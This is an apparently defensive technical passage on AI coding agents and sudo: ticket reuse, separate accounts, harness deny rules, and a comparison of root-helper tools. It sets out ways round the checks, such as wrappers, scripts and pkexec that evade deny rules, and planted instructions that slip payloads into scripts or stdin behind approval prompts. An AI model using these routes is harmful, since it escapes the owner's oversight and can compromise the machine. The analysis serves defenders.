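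ryan0270 wanted to choose for each job, with one approval for routine updates and separate checks for a package's first installation. Dana can do something similar by keeping the five-minute timeout for routine work and running `sudo -k` at the end of the job, before giving the agent anything less predictable.

### Lighter measures

Homebrew has already tried clearing the ticket before it runs code it doesn't trust. Its package definitions are Ruby programs that run in the user's terminal. Homebrew's *security audit report* lists sudo sessions left open by earlier commands as a weakness. The *Homebrew Comprehensive Report* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, includes the finding "Formula privilege escalation through sudo", which Homebrew (2024) marks as fixed.

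The fix made `brew` clear the user's ticket whenever it runs. bhavanki (2024), in *sudo timestamp reset may break scripts*, found that in version 4.3.12 even `brew --prefix`, which only prints a folder name, cleared the ticket. A script that used sudo before and after `brew` now prompted twice. When the script called Ansible, a tool that sets up machines automatically, the next root step failed because there was no terminal in which to enter the password. A Homebrew maintainer replied that almost any `brew` command might have to read untrusted code, and that the team knew of no way to restore the ticket afterwards.

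bhavanki's workaround was to run `brew` in its own pseudo-terminal. The script's ticket then survived, and `brew` probably couldn't use it. Harnesses that create a new pseudo-terminal and session for each command have the same effect.

Dana can use similar measures without changing sudo's settings. The table applies to the default ticket type and an agent running in Dana's terminal session, except where a measure changes the account.

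| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| `sudo -k` before starting the agent | reuse of earlier approvals in that window | approvals given after the agent starts |
| `sudo -N` for Dana's own commands | new tickets from those commands | tickets from any plain `sudo` call that Dana approves |
| a separate terminal for Dana's root commands | reuse of approvals given there | approvals given in the agent's terminal |
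| an account without sudo rights for the agent | the agent's own sudo commands | an agent that has Dana's password and switches accounts |
| logging | nothing | helps only after a command has run |

`sudo -k` is the easiest measure, but it works only until the next approval. If Dana pauses the agent, runs one sudo command in the same window and resumes the agent, sudo creates a new ticket. `sudo -N` would prevent that, but Dana would have to remember the option every time.

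Using a separate terminal is an easier habit to keep, because Dana only has to remember which window to use. It doesn't help with commands that Dana approves for the agent, since those leave a ticket in the agent's terminal. None of these habits affects a NOPASSWD rule, and neither does a zero timeout.

**A separate account** for the agent gives stronger protection, because sudo refuses the agent even if Dana has just authenticated, and NOPASSWD rules for Dana's account don't apply to it. Setup takes work, since the agent needs access to the project's files but preferably not to Dana's other files. Dana should also give the account its own login, for example through SSH, because an agent started with `su` from Dana's shell still shares Dana's terminal, and on some systems it could insert characters that Dana's shell later runs.

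Many developers could work this way most of the time. *Is it possible to install the OP CLI using brew without sudo?* (2022) describes a user who deliberately worked from a Mac account without sudo rights and had always been able to install Homebrew packages, until 1Password's command-line tool required root. An agent in such an account would have to stop at that package and leave it to Dana. Homebrew similarly advises contributors who use agents to isolate working copies and limit credentials.

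**Logging** can show afterwards which commands ran through sudo, but it may be off on a Mac. According to Tenable's *5.11 Ensure Logging Is Enabled for Sudo*, Apple added sudo events to the system log in macOS 14 and turned them off by default in macOS 15. The option `log_allowed` turns them back on, and DISA's *The macOS system must configure sudo to log events* requires it so that investigators can trace events. Even then, the log doesn't distinguish an agent's commands from Dana's, and it can capture sensitive data, such as an access token in a command.

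### Deny rules in the agent

Dana can also block sudo in the agent's own settings. In Claude Code, a deny rule for shell commands that begin with `sudo` makes the harness refuse them before they start. This works well against ordinary mistakes, such as a model getting a "permission denied" error and retrying the command with `sudo` in front. Dana also gets fewer authentication requests, so an unexpected one is easier to notice.

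The rule is weaker against other forms of the same command. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.1.113, released on 17 April, extended deny rules to commands run through `env`, `sudo`, `watch`, `ionice`, `setsid` and similar wrappers, which are programs that start other programs. `env sudo apt install jq` does the same as `sudo apt install jq`, but it begins with `env`, so a rule against `sudo` evidently didn't match it before the change. A rule against `rm` would likewise have missed `sudo rm`.

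Wrappers are only one way to start sudo. If the agent writes a build script that contains a sudo command and then runs `make install`, the harness compares its rules with the text `make install`. The harness would have to read the script, and every program the script calls, to find the sudo command. The agent could also use `pkexec` or `run0`, which a rule about sudo doesn't cover.

Other entries from the same week show how much else the harness has to get right. Hooks are scripts that can change a command before it runs, and version 2.1.110 fixed a fault where Claude Code didn't check the changed command against the deny rules. Version 2.1.113 fixed another that let some commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt. It also made the transcript show multi-line commands in full when the first line was a comment, because the old display could mislead a user about what had run.

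A limit set by the operating system doesn't depend on the command's text. An account without sudo rights gets the same refusal from sudo whether the call comes from the model, a wrapper or a script. On Linux, the `no_new_privs` flag stops sudo from becoming root just as reliably, but a harness that applies it only in its sandbox can still start a command outside, as the fault in Claude Code did. Dana can avoid relying on the harness by setting the flag on the whole agent:

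    setpriv --no-new-privs claude

The flag then also covers commands outside the sandbox. Dana still has to block `run0` and other system services separately, and has to run any sudo command the project needs in another window.

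## Root helpers written for agents: one touch per command or one unlock per session

Some developers found sudo's prompt and ticket a poor fit for agents, and by 2026 they had written several tools of their own. cc-sudo shows the user each root command, which the user approves with a touch. With sudo-me, tsudo and claude-sudo, the user approves once, and the agent can then run any root command until a timer runs out or the session ends.

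These are small personal projects. tsudo had three commits in May 2026, and sudo-me had seven in June. Their guides mention no outside security review, so the following description relies mostly on the makers' claims.

### How cc-sudo ties a touch to a command

According to the guide to *cc-sudo*, an agent that needs one root command shouldn't get a standing sudo grant or a NOPASSWD rule. The guide's example is `dscacheutil -flushcache`, which clears a Mac's cached network addresses.

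To set the tool up, Dana enters an administrator password once. The installer adds a sudoers rule and a small program called the verifier, which root owns, so an agent can't replace it. It also records the public half of a signing key whose private half stays in the Mac's Secure Enclave. After that, a call goes like this:

1. The agent runs `cc-sudo run -- dscacheutil -flushcache`, and cc-sudo passes the command to the verifier.
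2. The verifier creates a nonce, a random number that it accepts only once.
3. A helper program called authkit shows the command in a Touch ID prompt.
4. Dana touches the sensor, and the Secure Enclave signs the nonce and a hash of the command. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from data. In practice, any change to the data gives a different number.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the recorded key and runs the command it hashed.

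As yasyf, in *authkit*, describes it, the signed data is the following, where `‖` means "joined to":

    nonce ‖ SHA-256(command)

The nonce prevents replay. Suppose Dana approves `cp app.conf /etc/app.conf` on Monday, and a malicious program saves the signature. On Tuesday it changes `app.conf` and submits the same command with Monday's signature. The verifier has created a new nonce, so the old signature fails.

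The hash makes each signature valid for only one command. If the Secure Enclave signed only the nonce, a program could show Dana `ls`, get a signature, and then use it to run `rm -rf /`.

The hash also has to reflect where each argument begins and ends. `rm -rf "/tmp/old logs"` deletes one folder, while `rm -rf /tmp/old logs` deletes two. Both commands would have the same hash if authkit joined the arguments with spaces, so it puts each argument's length before the argument.

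With `pam_tid`, a touch leaves a ticket that later commands can use, whereas a cc-sudo approval covers only one command. But the approval doesn't prove that anyone touched the sensor, because the signing key also accepts the device passcode.

### What the prompt should show

A long command may not fit in a prompt, and an attacker could try to use that to push the harmful part out of sight. authkit cuts the middle out of an over-long argument and marks how many characters it left out. If it drops whole arguments, it shows how many. It also neutralises invisible characters that could make text appear in a different order.

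authkit doesn't let the calling program add a reason for the request. yasyf's argument is that the caller could then display a harmless explanation while Dana signed something else.

Other developers want the prompt to include the agent's reason for the request. Kovyrin (2026), in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents*, describes running many agents at once and getting Touch ID requests from a password manager that didn't show which agent had made them or why. Kovyrin's tool, Agent Secret, shows the command, its folder, the passwords or keys it needs and the agent's reason. Kovyrin treats the prompt as a short status report, and sometimes it's the first sign that an agent is starting to go wrong.

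The agent's stated reason can help Dana catch an honest mistake, such as a command that deletes a database when the reason given is "restart the web server". The reason is weak protection against a planted instruction, because whoever planted it can include a convincing reason with the command. The reason should therefore appear beside the command and never replace it.

*sudo-mcp* (0xMH, 2026) takes the riskier approach. Version 0.3.0 opens a password window that shows the agent's reason, but 0xMH doesn't say that it shows the command. The tool also leaves sudo's ticket caching on, so later calls within the timeout skip the window. The suggested Claude Code settings allow the tool in advance, so Claude Code doesn't prompt either. After Dana enters the password once, an agent could run more root commands without Dana seeing the commands or the reasons for them.

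### Refusals and approval from another Mac

cc-sudo returns a number so that the agent can tell why a command didn't run:

| Exit code | Meaning | Sensible response from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approved | continue |
| 103 | Dana refused | stop and ask what Dana wants |
| 104 | approval unavailable | do other work until Dana is back |
| 105 | the signature check failed | stop and report it |
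| 106 | the versions of cc-sudo's parts don't match | ask Dana to update the tool |

cc-sudo defines the codes and their meanings, and the responses are suggestions that an agent can ignore. After a refusal, it could send the same command again or try plain `sudo`, which might still have a valid ticket. cc-sudo also passes on the command's own exit code, so a program that exits with 103 would look like a refusal.

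Over SSH, in tmux or when the screen is locked, cc-sudo can send the request to a second Mac. Dana has to register that Mac's key beforehand with `cc-sudo trust`, which requires sudo. Dana then touches the sensor on the second Mac, and the command runs on the first.

The verifier accepts only a signature from the registered key, because any program that could reach the connection could send a bare "approved" message. The signed data also includes the name of the Mac that made the request, so a false "requested from" label makes the check fail. A valid signature proves that somebody approved the command at the second Mac, but that person may be in another building and unable to see what the agent is doing.

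### One approval for a whole session

AE-0's *sudo-me* addresses a different complaint, that agents get stuck at the password prompt. The session tools replace sudo's ticket with something that even a detached agent can access.

**sudo-me** collects Dana's password once and starts a background program as root. That program accepts commands from any process that sends it a 32-character random token. The token and the program's address are in `~/.sudo-me`, a file that only Dana's account can read. This keeps out other users, but not the agent or any infected package it installs, because both run as Dana.

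The background program stops after an idle period that Dana can set. As with sudo's ticket, regular use can probably keep it running all day. AE-0 describes no command log. The background program already runs as root, so later commands probably don't pass through sudo. If so, sudo's log would show only how the program started.

AE-0 has an option to require confirmation of each command, to protect against prompt injection. The background program keeps a hash of the settings so that malware in Dana's account can't quietly turn the protection off. But the build instructions install sudo-me in `~/.local/bin`, where an agent could replace it with a modified copy that saves Dana's password the next time Dana starts a session.

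**tsudo**, by duylddev, has a shorter default. Dana types the password locally and gives the agent a temporary token that lasts ten minutes, unless Dana chooses a longer period such as 30 minutes or an hour. The agent includes the token with each command, and tsudo passes the real password to `sudo -S`. This is meant to keep the password away from the agent.

It may not succeed. duylddev warns that the password remains on the machine for the token's lifetime, and that any process in the same account may be able to read the user's files. An agent following a planted instruction could look for the password in tsudo's session file. If the agent finds it, the password will still work after the ten-minute limit, until Dana changes it.

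tsudo's log records each command's arguments, folder, exit status and a danger rating. It leaves out standard input, so if an agent pipes twenty commands into `tsudo run -- sh`, the log shows `sh`. A separate check searches the log for suspicious commands, and duylddev warns that it can miss dangerous ones.

**claude-sudo** uses a temporary passwordless sudoers rule instead of a token. Burke explains that the wrapper adds the rule, starts Claude Code, and removes the rule when the session ends. Burke wrote it while setting up Linux on an old Surface Pro, where every other command needed sudo and had to be passed back and forth by hand. Running Claude Code as root would have worked too, but Burke thought it was a bad habit to form.

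The tool logs each sudo command with the time and context. Burke recommends it for disposable machines and fresh installations, and advises against it on a production server, a company machine or anyone's only computer. That's sound advice, since the rule probably grants the same access as any other NOPASSWD rule while the session lasts. The rule might remain in place if the wrapper crashes or the machine loses power.

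*mcp-sudo* (Kamaru, 2026) is at the far end of the range because it stores the sudo password in encrypted form until somebody clears it. It derives the encryption key from the machine's ID and the user's name. Any program in Dana's account can normally read both, so the encryption protects the password much better against someone who has only a copy of the file than against the agent.

| | Lifetime | What grants access | Who can use it | Command log |
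|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo's ticket | usually 5 or 15 minutes after the last use | a record in a file that root owns | commands in the same terminal session, by default | sudo's log |
| sudo-me | a set period after the last command | a token in `~/.sudo-me` | any process in Dana's account | none described |
| tsudo | 10 minutes by default | a token, with the password in a local file | any process that has the token or can read the password | `~/.tsudo/logs.jsonl` |
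| claude-sudo | until Claude Code exits | a temporary sudoers rule | probably any process in Dana's account | `~/.claude-sudo/audit.log` |

A default ticket is tied to a terminal, and none of these replacements has an equivalent limit. tsudo may be stricter in one respect, because Dana chooses the token's lifetime when creating it, and duylddev doesn't say that using the token extends it. Both logs are in Dana's home directory, so an agent that does something harmful could also edit the record of it.

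### Ten root commands with each tool

Suppose an agent sets up a test server with ten root commands, one every two minutes from 14:00 to 14:18. No ticket is valid at 14:00. At 14:09 the agent reads a downloaded guide containing a planted instruction to install a program that runs as root at every boot. The harness doesn't show Dana the commands, as can happen in Claude Code's default Auto mode. Dana creates each tsudo token just before the agent needs it.

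| Tool | Approvals for the ten commands | Commands shown for approval | The planted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| cc-sudo | 10 touches | 10 | appears in an extra prompt and needs a touch |
| sudo-me | 1 password | 0 | runs |
| sudo-me with confirmation | 1 password and 10 confirmations | 10 | appears in an extra confirmation |
| tsudo, 10-minute tokens | 2 passwords | 0 | runs |
| claude-sudo | 1 password at most | 0 | runs |
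| plain sudo in a shared terminal | 1 password | 0 | runs |

tsudo needs a second password because the first token expires just before the command at 14:10. This doesn't help against the planted command, which arrives a minute earlier. duylddev's workflow has the agent show each root command before running it, but that depends on the model following its instructions, and a planted instruction may persuade it not to.

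If the planted command added a permanent NOPASSWD rule, neither an expired token nor claude-sudo's cleanup would remove it.

cc-sudo gives Dana a chance to refuse. The prompt might show a command that copies an unfamiliar file into a folder of startup programs. Someone who has followed the job could well notice that, but someone who has just approved five similar commands might not.

sudo-me's confirmations show Dana just as many commands, but they may be weaker evidence that a person responded. They can appear in a window or in a terminal. If the terminal is one that the harness controls, the agent might be able to type the answer itself.

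Dana could also get a per-command prompt from sudo itself. In *You can use Touch ID for sudo*, Valauskas (2026) uses a custom PAM module whose Touch ID prompt shows who is asking and the full command. Valauskas needed it because a docking station that constantly captures the screen kept Apple's module from offering Touch ID. An agent wrote the replacement, and Valauskas reported two months of daily use without problems.

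This prompt is also skipped while a ticket is valid, so in the shared terminal it would show Dana only the first of the ten commands unless the timeout were zero.

### When the agent wrote the script

The prompt in cc-sudo can show this command in full:

    /bin/sh /Users/dana/project/setup.sh

It shows that a script will run as root, but not what the script does. If the agent wrote `setup.sh` two minutes earlier, Dana has to open the file to judge the request. The hash doesn't help, because it covers the command's text and not the contents of the file.

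A planted instruction therefore works better if it tells the agent to add a line to a script or configuration file that Dana already expects to install, rather than to run an extra command. The job still needs ten touches, and all ten prompts look the same as they would without the added line.

Even if Dana reads the script first, the agent can change it before the touch. *Exec approvals*, from the documentation for another agent tool, OpenClaw (version 2026.6.9), describes a partial remedy. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact command, the folder it runs in and, where they apply, its environment settings and the program's location. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record the script file, and it refuses to run the script if the file has changed since the approval.

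But a script can load other files, and one project command may start several programs, so OpenClaw refuses a request when it can't identify exactly one file. It calls the protection "best-effort". Even when the protection works, it guarantees only that the approved script is the one that runs, so Dana still has to read the script.

Passing the whole script to `sh -c` doesn't solve the problem either. cc-sudo's hash would cover every character of a forty-line script, but authkit may cut out the middle of an argument that long. Dana would see that text was missing and could refuse, but couldn't read the missing text in the prompt.

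Standard input causes the same problem. cc-sudo connects the caller's input to the approved command, so Dana might see only `tee /etc/hosts` while the agent supplies the new contents separately. A request for plain `sh` is worse, as it is with `sudo sh`, because the shell can run any commands the agent supplies as input.

Dana can judge a command best when its arguments contain everything that matters, as with `dscacheutil -flushcache` or a service restart. For a script, it's safer to copy the file somewhere the agent can't change it, read the copy, and approve a command that runs that copy. That's slow for ten small jobs but reasonable if one script replaces them.

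### A Touch ID request for every shell command

Most shell commands an agent runs don't need root, but a badly placed check can apply to all of them. *Every Bash Command Triggered Touch ID* (February 2026) describes a Mac on which Claude Code caused dozens of Touch ID requests per session, even for `ls` and `git status`.

The Touch ID requirement came from the password manager 1Password, not sudo. The developer's `.zshenv` file, which the zsh shell reads every time it starts, fetched two access keys from 1Password. In an ordinary terminal window this happened once, and the developer could then work for hours. Claude Code started a new shell for each command, so each command read the file again.

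The developer fixed this in about ten minutes by saving the keys in ordinary files, and the requests stopped. The keys had been in memory only while a shell was using them, but now they were on disk, where programs in the developer's account, including the agent, could normally read them. The developer accepted this for local development keys but wouldn't have for production keys.

On a Mac with this fault, cc-sudo's prompt would at least look different from the others because it shows a command.

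Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that users of Amazon's Kiro CLI approved 97.1% of permission requests in a sample week. In the same week, 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that let every tool run without approval. Users rarely refused a request, but the figures don't measure how many bad commands they approved, because the requests covered all kinds of actions and most may well have been harmless.

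Giri and Raina conclude that prompts "only add value when the decision is real". Their answer is to have a second model approve routine actions. For root commands, Valauskas passes on a reader's simpler suggestion to allow chosen commands in advance with NOPASSWD and keep Touch ID for the rest. Valauskas warns that the example given, the debugger `gdb`, can start a shell, so allowing it without a password amounts to giving the agent root.
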